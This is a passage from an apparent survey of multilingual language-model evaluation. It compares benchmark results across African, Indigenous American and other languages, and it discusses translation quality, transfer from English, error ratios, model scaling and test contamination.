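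There are exceptions, especially where the native test covers different material. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o led the Chinese model Qwen-Max 78.4% to 72.7% on translated Chinese questions, but Qwen-Max led 85.1% to 78.2% on Chinese exam questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated MMLU with native tests for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the two rankings of the models, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.89 for tests of school and professional knowledge but was only 0.51 for facts about Sweden.

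The ranking of languages is the hardest finding to trust. On XNLI's human translations, XLM-R scored 74.0% in Urdu, 3.2 points below Hindi and 4.3 below Thai. On machine translations of the same items, the three languages were within 0.3 points of each other, so Urdu's lower score was largely due to a problem with the test. Swahili scored lowest on both versions, and on the machine-translated version it was 4.5 points below the next language.

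## What happens in languages with little digital text?

Swahili had the lowest scores on XNLI, but it has far more text online than most African languages, and XLM-R's pretraining included it. AmericasNLI and MasakhaNER test languages with much less online text. AmericasNLI covers inference in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which was in XLM-R's pretraining data. MasakhaNER tests whether a model can find names in African news. Every AmericasNLI item is a translation, and only part of MasakhaNER was originally written in the language being tested, although people often group the two together as natively written. In MasakhaNER 2.0, nine of the 20 languages use text collected in the language itself, and the other eleven use news translated from English or French.

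### Inference in languages absent from pretraining

Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *AmericasNLI*, started from the Spanish version of XNLI because translators who work from Spanish are easier to find than those who work from English. The items were therefore translated twice, from English into Spanish and then into a language such as Quechua. The team chose conversations and letters, which it judged easier to translate. Most languages have 750 test items. Quechua has 8 to 10 million speakers. Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, has about 7,000, and people have written it for only about 40 years. The Otomí items are in a variant with fewer than 100 speakers.

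Either of the two rounds of translation could make a copied label wrong. To check the labels, an annotator relabeled 450 items in three languages and matched the original label on 81.8% in English, 71.6% in Spanish and 76.4% in Bribri. Agreement was higher in Bribri than in the Spanish it was translated from, so the second translation seems to have done little damage. But the check used one annotator and covered only one of the ten languages, Bribri.

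After fine-tuning on English, the smaller version of XLM-R averaged 38.48% accuracy across the ten languages, compared with about 33% for guessing and 74.20% on the 15 languages in XNLI. Guessing on 750 items would usually score between about 30% and 37%, so the model's 36.1% in Aymara could be luck, but its 42.6% in Nahuatl is well above that range.

A version of the model trained and tested on hypotheses alone scored 33.4%, so the model must get the extra five points by comparing the two sentences. It may be relying on shared words, a shortcut that works even in an unknown language. In one Quechua item, the premise contains "Mamay wasipim kachkani" ("Mama, I'm home") and the hypothesis contains "wasinman" and "mamanta". The stems "wasi" (house) and "mama" appear in both, so a model could predict "entailment" from the repetition without learning either word.

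Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried continued pretraining. Before fine-tuning XLM-R on English, they trained it further to fill in hidden words in text from one target language. This needs no labels or translations, but it produces a separate model for each language. The table shows accuracy for seven of the languages and the number of sentences the team had in each.

| Language | Sentences | Zero-shot | After continued pretraining | Translate-train |
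|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 125,008 | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Guaraní | 26,032 | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Nahuatl | 16,145 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Rarámuri | 14,720 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
| Bribri | 7,508 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Aymara | 6,531 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| Otomí | 4,889 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Average of all ten | – | 38.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 |

The average gain of 5.2 points is misleading because Quechua (24.5 points) and Guaraní (13.0) account for nearly three-quarters of the total. The other eight languages gained only 1.8 points on average, and Otomí's score fell slightly. Quechua had about 25 times as much text as Otomí, which is probably the main reason for the difference between them. But the amount of text doesn't explain everything, since Aymara gained twice as much as Rarámuri from less than half as many sentences.

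### Why poor machine translations helped

Translate-train did best, with an average of 49.12%. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a translation system for each language on between 3,883 and 125,008 sentence pairs, then used it to translate the Spanish version of XNLI's training data. The translations were terrible; one Nahuatl premise, for example, is a single phrase repeated six times.

This may have worked because each language received nearly 400,000 labeled examples. If the translation system gets even some words right, the model can learn which words go with which labels, while the wrong words are scattered across all three labels and largely cancel out. Errors in a single test item can't cancel out. That would explain why translate-test, which used equally weak systems to translate the test items into Spanish, reached only 40.22%.

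Shortcuts probably explain much of the gain too. When the researchers removed the premises from the translated data, the model still scored 44.23%, so the hypothesis alone could account for about 11 of the 16 points by which translate-train beat guessing. For example, even a crude translation system would preserve the link between negation and contradiction if it translated the Spanish "no" consistently. With continued pretraining, the model scored only 36.2% from the hypothesis alone, and adding the premise raised accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 4.9 for translate-train. These differences are rough estimates, because a model given both sentences may not use the same shortcuts. Still, there is little sign that translate-train made XLM-R better at inference itself.

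Translate-train's lead over continued pretraining also shrank with a larger model. On the eight languages where every model trained successfully, the lead was 6.5 points with the smaller XLM-R and 2 points with the large one.

Translation systems have since improved. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) lists scores from a shared task for these languages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference. The 2021 baseline scored 19.3 in Guaraní and 15.7 in Aymara, and the best systems of 2023 scored 40.4 and 33.4. Translate-train should benefit, since its accuracy in the ten languages correlated closely with translation quality.

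### Marking names in African news

In named entity recognition, a model has to mark where each name in a text begins and ends and label its type. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The Emir of Kano turbaned Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria". Kano and Nigeria are locations, Zhang is a person, and "18 years" counts as a date. The ten languages in the dataset spell Nigeria in six ways, including "Najeriya" in Hausa. Amharic has no capital letters, so a model can't use them to find names.

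The dataset came from Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages. Its members, working as unpaid volunteers, collected and labeled local news, and all the annotators are among the paper's authors. The second version, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), has 4,800 to 11,000 sentences in each of 20 languages. For each language, three paid native speakers annotated the sentences under a coordinator who had first practiced on 100 English sentences.

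The coordinators then discussed disagreements with their teams. In Nigerian Pidgin, this raised agreement from 0.648 to 0.966 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The high published figures therefore reflect careful discussion more than how often speakers agree independently. A program also flagged likely mistakes, such as "Province" left unmarked when annotators usually marked it as part of a name. Checking these was voluntary, and the teams for ten of the 20 languages corrected everything flagged.

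The speakers labeled the news after it had been translated, so a mistranslation could not make a label wrong, as it can in XNLI, where labels are copied from the original text. The wording could still be unnatural, although the team noticed no serious problems. More than half of the names in the dataset are African, which makes it a better test of local use than translations of English news from abroad would be.

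### Capitals in the middle of a word

MasakhaNER 2.0 compared 42 source languages, 21 of them African, by fine-tuning mDeBERTaV3, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, to recognize names in one language at a time. It tested each resulting model on the 20 languages in the dataset. Training on English gave an average F1 of 56.9, and using the best source for each target raised the average to 71.3. The last column below shows the results with the source recommended by LangRank, a program that predicts which language will transfer best.

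| Target language | English source | Best source | LangRank's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 24.5 | 83.7 (isiZulu) | 83.7 (isiZulu) |
| Shona | 37.1 | 77.5 (isiZulu) | 32.4 (Swahili) |
| isiZulu | 44.7 | 82.1 (isiXhosa) | 82.1 (isiXhosa) |
| Wolof | 44.8 | 62.0 (Fon) | 62.0 (Fon) |
| Chichewa | 80.1 | 81.8 (Swahili) | 65.5 (isiZulu) |
| Swahili | 87.9 | 88.7 (German) | 84.5 (Italian) |
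| Average of all 20 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 64.2 |

Nearly half of the 14-point gain comes from isiXhosa, Shona and isiZulu. The average gain in the other 17 languages is about 9 points.

These three languages, like other Bantu languages, sort nouns into classes and mark each class with a prefix. In isiZulu, "umuntu" means "person" and "abantu" means "people". Personal names also take a prefix, but the capital stays on the name itself, so the name Sipho appears in a sentence as "uSipho". The name "isiZulu" follows the same rule. A model trained on English learns that names begin with a capital, but "uSipho" begins with a small letter.

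Several results suggest that capitals are the problem. isiXhosa is one of only three languages in the dataset that mDeBERTaV3 was pretrained on, so lack of exposure can't explain its score of 24.5. The team also trained a different encoder on nine African languages at once, including three Bantu languages but none with capitals inside words. It scored 42.5 in Shona and 47.4 in isiXhosa, compared with 79.4 in Setswana, a Bantu language of southern Africa that was also missing from the training data but doesn't put capitals inside words.

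Capitals are unlikely to be the only factor, since isiZulu reached 64.3 in that experiment. isiZulu and isiXhosa are also closely related, and their texts come from the same newspaper, both of which would help transfer between them anyway. Removing capitals from both the training and test data would show how much they matter.

### English as the default source

The 14-point gain overstates what a developer could expect, because the team picked the best source using scores on the target-language test. Like picking an oracle checkpoint, this requires labels in the target language. LangRank instead picks a source using features such as the distance between the places where two languages are spoken and the number of names their datasets share. Its first choices averaged 7.3 points above English, so about half of the gain was available without testing every source on the target language. But for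 five target languages, its choice did worse than English, by almost 15 points in Chichewa.

English averaged 56.9 as a source language, close to the average of 57.3 for African sources and above the 51.7 for non-African ones. Shona was the best source, with an average of 64. A developer who picks an African source language without checking how well it fits the target could easily do no better than with English.

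It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the language itself. Neighboring languages share names of politicians and cities as well as grammar, and geographic distance and shared names were LangRank's most useful features. In the first MasakhaNER, XLM-R averaged 53.1 on six African languages after training on about 1,900 Hausa sentences, but only 37.2 after training on more than 14,000 English ones. But the Hausa data came from the same annotation project as the test data, while the English data came from a 2003 dataset. A fairer comparison would use English-language news from Africa, labeled by the same team.

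Natural language inference shows no comparable advantage for a source language closer to the target. Speakers of many of the AmericasNLI languages mix in Spanish words, but XLM-R averaged 37.99% after training on Spanish and 38.48% after training on English. On the 15 XNLI languages, training on Spanish gave better results than training on English (75.35% to 74.20%). But the Spanish training data was machine-translated, and training on translated text can by itself raise XNLI scores by about two points. The MasakhaNER results are good evidence against relying on English as the source language for named entity recognition, but not against relying on it for every task.

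For anyone who can hire a native speaker, annotating a few hundred sentences is simpler than relying on zero-shot transfer. MasakhaNER 2.0 estimates that annotating 500 sentences takes about two and a half hours. Training on 500 target-language sentences gave an average F1 above 75, slightly better than zero-shot transfer from the best source language.

### Scores of large language models

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) extended three English tests to 17 African languages. AfriXNLI takes items from XNLI, AfriMMLU takes questions from five school and professional subjects, and AfriMGSM takes school mathematics problems from MGSM. Language coordinators recruited professional translators and checked their work before paying them. Community members therefore oversaw the benchmark, but its items are translations, mostly from English but from French for three languages. These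 are the accuracies of GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024.

| Language | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Lingala | 32.7 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Wolof | 52.7 | 37.8 | 28.0 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Average of African languages | 64.3 | 60.0 | 52.6 |

The Lingala result on AfriXNLI is probably due to a fault in the data. Every model with per-language scores in the paper scored within about a point of the 33.3% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o answered most of the Lingala questions on the other two tests correctly. Labels that no longer match their sentences would produce this pattern.

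AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller encoder with 559 million parameters, did slightly better than GPT-4o on AfriXNLI, averaging 65.7% after fine-tuning on English examples alone. Its pretraining covered every language in the test. *AfroBench* (2023), which now combines 15 tasks in 64 African languages, also found that prompted models did worse than fine-tuned ones. Translating the tests into English raised the open model Gemma 2 27B's average across the three tasks from 37.1% to 48.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 59.0% to 49.6%. GPT-4o probably had less to gain because it already did much better in the African languages.

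Scores have risen quickly in some languages. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that accuracy on a Yoruba test about common misconceptions rose from 28.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51.1% with GPT-4o. On the Swahili version of MGSM, GPT-4o scored 78.8% and GPT-5 scored 95.2%. But Swahili has the best results of any African language in IrokoBench, so its progress is a poor predictor of progress in Ewe or Wolof.

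In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, still did better in English than it did on average across 14 African languages. The gap varied by task. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translating into African languages was noticeably harder for the models.

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday reasoning. One part has 100 items for each of 136 language varieties, nearly all written directly in the language and checked by native speakers. Another part has 103 English questions translated into 131 varieties, so that results can be compared directly across languages. On the translated part, the best open model averaged more than 25% lower in languages of Sub-Saharan Africa than in European or East Asian ones. The best proprietary model had a gap of 68% between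 its strongest and weakest languages, so it scored at most about 32% in its weakest, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

### Adapting larger models

AmericasNLI adapted XLM-R to one language at a time, but a single model can also be adapted to many. *Natural language processing for African languages* describes AfroXLMR, an XLM-R encoder further pretrained on 17 African languages plus English, French and Arabic. Including those three improved transfer from them to the African languages. In MasakhaNER 2.0, with training data in each target language, the large AfroXLMR averaged 87.0 and the large XLM-R averaged 85.1.

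In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to general-purpose language models. They trained Gemma 3 12B on about 22 billion tokens (pieces of words), mostly in 20 African languages, and repeated the text several times for the languages that had the least. Some versions were also trained on code, mathematics and GPT-4.1 translations of English texts into 17 of the languages. The table gives average scores in the African languages.

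| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Translation | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 52.5 | 39.8 | 48.2 | 24.1 |
| Further training on ordinary text | 65.8 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| With code, mathematics and translations added | 66.2 | 44.6 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| Google's instruction-tuned version | 47.8 | 40.2 | 46.8 | 36.5 |

More text in the target languages greatly improved translation and helped with inference, but it didn't help with school subjects or mathematics. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of its reasoning ability while training on ordinary web text. Adding code, mathematics and translations raised the mathematics score by 7 points. Google's instruction tuning raised the score even more without the extra African text, so the base model's weakness in mathematics was partly unrelated to the languages.

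Adaptation can also make a model worse at tasks unlike its new training data. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as tutors for English speakers learning African languages, with GPT-5.2 judging the answers. The adapted AfriqueLLM models did worse than the models they were built from, possibly because their further training focused on using African languages rather than explaining them in English.

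## How are large language models compared across languages?

In XNLI and XTREME, researchers control which language a model learns its task from. They fine-tune an encoder on English examples and test it in Thai, so it can only have learned the labels from English. A large language model answers questions without this fine-tuning. The user writes a question in Thai, sometimes with instructions and a few solved examples. The model may have learned the task from English web pages, Thai exam papers or translated exercises that the developer added during training.

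Outsiders usually can't find out which languages a model was trained on. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) gives the share of each language in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. English made up 78%, Thai 0.04% and Swahili 0.005%. Newer documents can reveal much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. It says that output quality varies by language, but it doesn't list the training languages or their shares.

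The term "zero-shot" has also changed meaning. Hu and colleagues used it to mean that the training data had no labeled examples of the task in the target language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, uses it for scores from prompts that contain no solved examples. The PaLM paper uses it for prompts with several solved examples in English followed by a problem in another language. Only Hu and colleagues' definition restricts the training data.

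Without a controlled English training set, test scores are weak evidence about whether a skill learned only in English transfers to other languages. If a language model does well in Thai, some of its skill may come from Thai training data. If it does badly in Swahili, it may have failed to apply what it learned in English, or its training data may have included too little Swahili. The scores are still good evidence of how much worse a model works for Swahili speakers than for English speakers. Researchers can restore some control by training a language model further in one language at a time, as Dobler and colleagues did with reasoning puzzles, but the pretraining data may already have included similar puzzles.

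### MGSM and the language of the reasoning

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) is the mathematics test in which Peter and colleagues found many French errors. It consists of the first 250 problems in the test set of GSM8K, an English collection, translated by professionals. Most of the problems need several steps of arithmetic. The translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and their agency checked their work for overlap with the output of popular translation systems.

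Every answer in MGSM is a number written in the same digits in every language, so a program can grade it, and guessing rarely works. MGSM's main weakness is its small size. Each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points.

The 2022 paper used MGSM to compare four ways of prompting. Given a German problem, for example, the model could answer immediately, write out its reasoning in German, write out its reasoning in English, or receive a machine translation of the problem and solve that in English. The prompts began with up to six solved examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy in Swahili and average accuracy over the ten languages other than English.

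| Method | GPT-3, Swahili | GPT-3, average | PaLM, Swahili | PaLM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.8 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| Reasoning in the language of the problem | 11.2 | 23.7 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| Reasoning in English | 20.8 | 29.2 | 44.4 | 50.1 |
| Problem translated into English | 37.6 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 54.2 |

On the English problems, GPT-3 scored 53.6% and PaLM 62.4% when they wrote out their reasoning. PaLM scored 27.2 points lower in Swahili when it also reasoned in Swahili. Letting it reason in English recovered 9.2 of those points, and translating the problem into English recovered another 6.8. So about a third of the gap came from writing Swahili rather than understanding it. PaLM did better with English reasoning in eight of the ten languages. The exceptions were Thai and Chinese, where the differences are too small to be reliable with 250 problems.

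The language of the solved examples mattered even more. PaLM averaged 50.1% on non-English problems when it reasoned in English after examples in the problem's language, but only 32.0% after examples in English alone. Its Thai score fell from 49.6% to 17.2%. With one example each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, it scored 46.8% in Thai, even without a Thai example. PaLM could therefore evidently solve many Thai problems that it got wrong after only English examples. Similarly, GPT-3.5 replied after English examples that it did not understand Quechua.

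The transfer gap of a prompted model depends partly on the prompt. For PaLM on MGSM, the gap was 30.4 points with English examples, 12.3 with examples in the target language and 9.8 with the mixed set. A single reported gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the prompt in detail.

These results are now out of date. On MGSM with Peter and colleagues' corrections, GPT-5's average score in languages other than English was within 0.4 points, or one problem in 250, of its English score. MGSM can no longer measure differences between its languages for models that strong, but it remains useful for smaller ones.

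### Reading comprehension in 122 language variants

MGSM covers only ten languages besides English. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, built a reading test in 122 variants of 115 languages. Seven languages appear in two scripts, such as Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters. The test has 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 short passages from Wikinews, a travel guide and a children's reference site. Human translators had already translated the passages for an earlier benchmark.

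The questions were first written in English. One passage explains that most insects can fold their wings back, which lets them fit into more small hiding places. The question asks what this ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so spotting a familiar word is not enough to find the answer. To check for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used only which words occurred. It got 28% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the best such score on an older test was 44%.

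Experts then translated the questions and answers without machine translation. Unlike XNLI's translators, they could see the translated passage, and a second person proofread their work. The paper prints a sample item in four languages, and the Khmer version still has a mistake. One of its two questions is about the Australian government and Kyoto, but the four answers to it are about insects. If the dataset has the same mistake, no model can answer that question.

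In 2023 the test gave a striking picture of how language models differed from encoders.

| Model | Method | English | Average of other variants | Variants at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Five English examples in the prompt | 90.9 | 47.7 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | English instructions only | 87.7 | 50.7 | 29.2% |
| XLM-R | Fine-tuned on English | 76.2 | 53.8 | 15.6% |
| InfoXLM | Fine-tuned on English | 79.3 | 56.0 | 28.7% |
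| InfoXLM | Fine-tuned with machine translations | 81.2 | 59.8 | 36.9% |

XLM-R has less than a hundredth of Llama 2's parameters. It scored almost 15 points lower than Llama 2 in English but six points higher on average in other languages. GPT-3.5's ability was concentrated in fewer languages than XLM-R's. It reached 70% in nearly twice as many language variants as XLM-R, but it reached 50% in only 44.2% of the variants tested, compared with 64.8% for XLM-R.

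Belebele measures reading and very little else, because the passage contains the answer. A high score in Wolof would not mean that a model can write Wolof or knows anything about Senegal. The English version is also becoming too easy. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) tested fairly small open models in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The three best scored 90% to 93% in English, while scores in Yoruba were below 32%.

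### How Global-MMLU got its translations

The most widely used multilingual test for new models is a translation of MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) provides it in 42 languages, including English, and labels a sample of the questions by whether the answer depends on knowledge of a particular culture. Translation quality varies a good deal by language.

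| Source of the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional translations | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate, with edits by paid professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| Google Translate, with edits by volunteers | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
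| Google Translate only | Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja (Chichewa), Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |

Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over a language model partly because models tend to favor text they generated. The paid professionals changed an average of 789 questions per language and the volunteers changed 362, so most questions in those 15 languages still have Google's wording. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to count as community-translated.

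With so many questions, sampling error is small, about 0.4 points either way for a score of 93%. But eight of the 12 languages that Anthropic treats as low-resource in its own tests, including Igbo, Hausa and Nepali, have only unedited machine translations. A low score in one of these eight could therefore come from the model or the translation.

### Scores of the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) gives accuracy figures for three Claude models and for models from Google and OpenAI, all from Anthropic's own tests. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the low-resource average as a percentage of the English score and the number of errors in low-resource languages for every error in English.

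| Model | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Percent of English | Errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 87.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 83.8 | 90.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.4 | 94.7 | 1.9 |

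The English scores are within 1.5 points of each other, which suggests that the test is near its ceiling in English. It is also fairly close to its ceiling in the high- and mid-resource languages. The models differ mostly in the low-resource languages. Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.8 points in Nepali but 12.6 in Yoruba, 14.2 in Chichewa and 16.2 in Igbo.

Chichewa and Igbo are among the languages with only machine translations, so bad translations could explain some of Sonnet 4.6's losses in them. But Gemini 3 Pro answered 88.1% of the same Igbo questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Bad translations should lower both models' scores, so most of Sonnet 4.6's loss in Igbo probably comes from its own weakness in the language. Gemini's lowest score was in Yoruba, which has professional translations.

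The comparison between companies is less exact than it looks in the table, because the models did different amounts of reasoning before answering. On a sample of English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Reasoning helps, since Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points lower across the whole test with it switched off. But it can't explain all the differences in scores, because GPT-5.2 Pro used the fewest tokens and still did better than every Claude model in the low-resource languages.

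For its current models, Anthropic publishes each score only as a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Progress has been fast. In February, Opus 4.6's Yoruba score was 86.6% of its English score, which is about where Haiku, the smallest of the current models, is now. The remaining gap depends heavily on which model people can afford.

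There are two reasons to be cautious about the top row. First, the scores leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These make up as much as 1.7% of the total, which is more than Fable 5.2's shortfall in any language. Second, besides English, the table covers only the 14 languages for which OpenAI commissioned professional translations. Choosing these languages is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves out Igbo, Chichewa, Shona and Somali, four of the five languages in which Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

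### Percent of English and error rates

Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can make the gap look small. Suppose a model scores 95% in English and 90% in another language. The second score is 94.7% of the first, but the model gives twice as many wrong answers in that language, 10 per 100 questions instead of 5.

In general, let e be the accuracy in English and r the other language's score as a fraction of it. The number of errors in the other language for each error in English is

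(1 − re) / (1 − e) = 1 + e(1 − r) / (1 − e).

As English accuracy e approaches 1, the denominator shrinks, so the same relative score r means more errors relative to English. Haiku 5.5's relative score of 87.0% in Yoruba would mean 2.2 times as many errors as in English if its English accuracy were 90%, and 3.5 times as many if it were 95%. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5.2 would make 1.1 and 1.3 times as many errors. Choosing between these estimates requires the models' English scores.

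The two measures can also rank models differently. Opus 4.6 kept a larger share of its English score in low-resource languages than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it made slightly more errors there per English error. Opus 4.6 was more accurate in both English and the low-resource languages, and its error ratio was higher because it made so few errors in English. Error ratios therefore have the same flaw as the transfer gap, since a model can improve on either measure by getting worse in English.

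Wrong answer keys would distort the ratio further. If, say, three of every 100 MMLU questions had a wrong key, a model that answered them correctly would lose three percentage points in every language. Sonnet 4.6's error rates of 7.1% in English and 23.3% in Igbo would then include only 4.1 and 20.3 points of real errors, and the ratio would rise from 3.3 to 5.0. The safest practice is to publish the accuracy in each language so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

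### Does scale narrow the gap?

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 languages and includes 12 tests translated from English into the others. The tests include MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which a separate benchmark, MMLU-ProX, also offers in many languages. GPT-4o translated each item, translated it back into English, and rated how well the meaning had survived. The researchers had it redo items with low ratings. When they dropped a faulty or culturally specific item in one language, they dropped it in all of them.

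People rated 2,000 items in each of 17 languages. On a smaller sample, they judged the translations about as faithful as OpenAI's professional ones, except in Chinese, where they judged them less faithful. The other languages had no such check. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, a situation Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Han and colleagues concluded that the gap between English and other languages does not consistently narrow as models grow. The open Qwen2.5 models illustrate this on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

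| Parameters | English | Average | Gap | Errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.0 | 29.4 | 20.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 65.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 80.7 | 45.6 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| 32 billion | 81.5 | 49.4 | 32.1 | 2.7 |
| 72 billion | 83.8 | 55.0 | 28.8 | 2.8 |

The smallest model has the smallest gap because it is close to guessing in most languages and mediocre in English. As models get larger, the gap widens while English improves faster, then narrows once English levels off. However, the ratio of errors does not move closer to equality in models above 14 billion parameters, because their error rates fall by about the same proportion in all languages.

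The pattern differs by task. On BMLAMA, a test of recalling facts, the gap for the newer Qwen3 models fell steadily with size, from 32.2 points to 21.1. These are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers scored most tests by the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. That method gave MMLU averages of only 26% to 36%, near the 25% expected from guessing. These results are weak evidence about finished products, and the newest Claude models' strong results show that small gaps are possible on at least one test.

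MuBench instead scored GPT-4o, from May 2024, by exact matching of its written answers. The model averaged 78% in English, 76% in French and 65% in German across the tests. The low German score seems more likely to come from faults in the format of the answers, like those that lowered MGSM scores in French and Bengali, than from GPT-4o being that much worse at German than at French.

Because all 61 versions contain the same items, Han and colleagues could also count how often a model chose the same answer in two languages, whether right or wrong, which helps explain low scores. A model that gives the same wrong answer in English and Thai probably lacks the knowledge, while one that answers correctly only in English has it but fails to use it in Thai. Agreement was highest within language families and nearly perfect for some pairs, such as Croatian and Serbian. In another test, the researchers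 mixed languages within a question, and larger models did not reliably handle these questions better.

On Global PIQA, which covers many more language varieties than MuBench, even the best proprietary model did far worse in its weakest languages than in its strongest. A model that scores almost equally well across Global-MMLU's 14 best-translated languages may therefore not do so across small languages. Global PIQA has about 100 questions per variety, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of eight points. This makes the benchmark better for comparing regions than individual languages.

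### Contamination and regenerated questions

All these tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic warns that this could affect many of its results, although it tries to remove test questions from its training data. A model may have seen the translations too. Global-MMLU came out in 2024, well before the June 2026 knowledge cutoff that Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.1.

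Contamination can distort the transfer gap in either direction. If a model has memorized only the English answers, its English score is too high and the gap looks too large. If it has also memorized the translated versions, or can apply a memorized English answer to a Swahili question, the gap looks too small, because the model appears to reason well in Swahili when it is recognizing a familiar question.

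One remedy is to generate new questions from templates. In a problem about buying fruit, a program can change the buyer's name, the colors of the apples and the numbers, and compute the new answer. Ojewale and colleagues took 5,000 such problems from an English set based on GSM8K and used Google Translate to translate them into languages including French, Spanish, Hindi and Yoruba. They then tested models on samples of 500.

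They report drops of 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish compared with MGSM. Memorized English answers would explain the larger drop in English. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the best and worst of these three languages shrank from 14.4 points on MGSM to 8.6 on the new problems, which fits the same explanation.

But a cleaner set of problems would shrink the gap even if no model had memorized anything, because errors in MGSM's French version lowered French scores. The reported drops are also hard to reconcile with the paper's English scores, which ranged from 44% to 86% on MGSM and from 49% to 87% on the new problems. The results are at most weak evidence of contamination, and they are of little use for judging Claude, GPT or Gemini because most of the models tested were small open ones.

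The same paper's instruction-following test may matter more for judging everyday use. It has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as how a response should begin or end. Qwen3-8B's best and worst scores among English, French and Spanish differed by 27.4 points on this test, compared with 4.8 on a translated MMLU and 3.0 on Belebele. In Yoruba, the models failed every instruction about how to start or end a response. Translation errors could explain some of this, since the researchers used Google Translate and had speakers check only 10 to 20 examples per dataset. Still, a model that answers multiple-choice questions nearly as well in French as in English may be much worse at following instructions in French.

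## Which languages lose most, and why?

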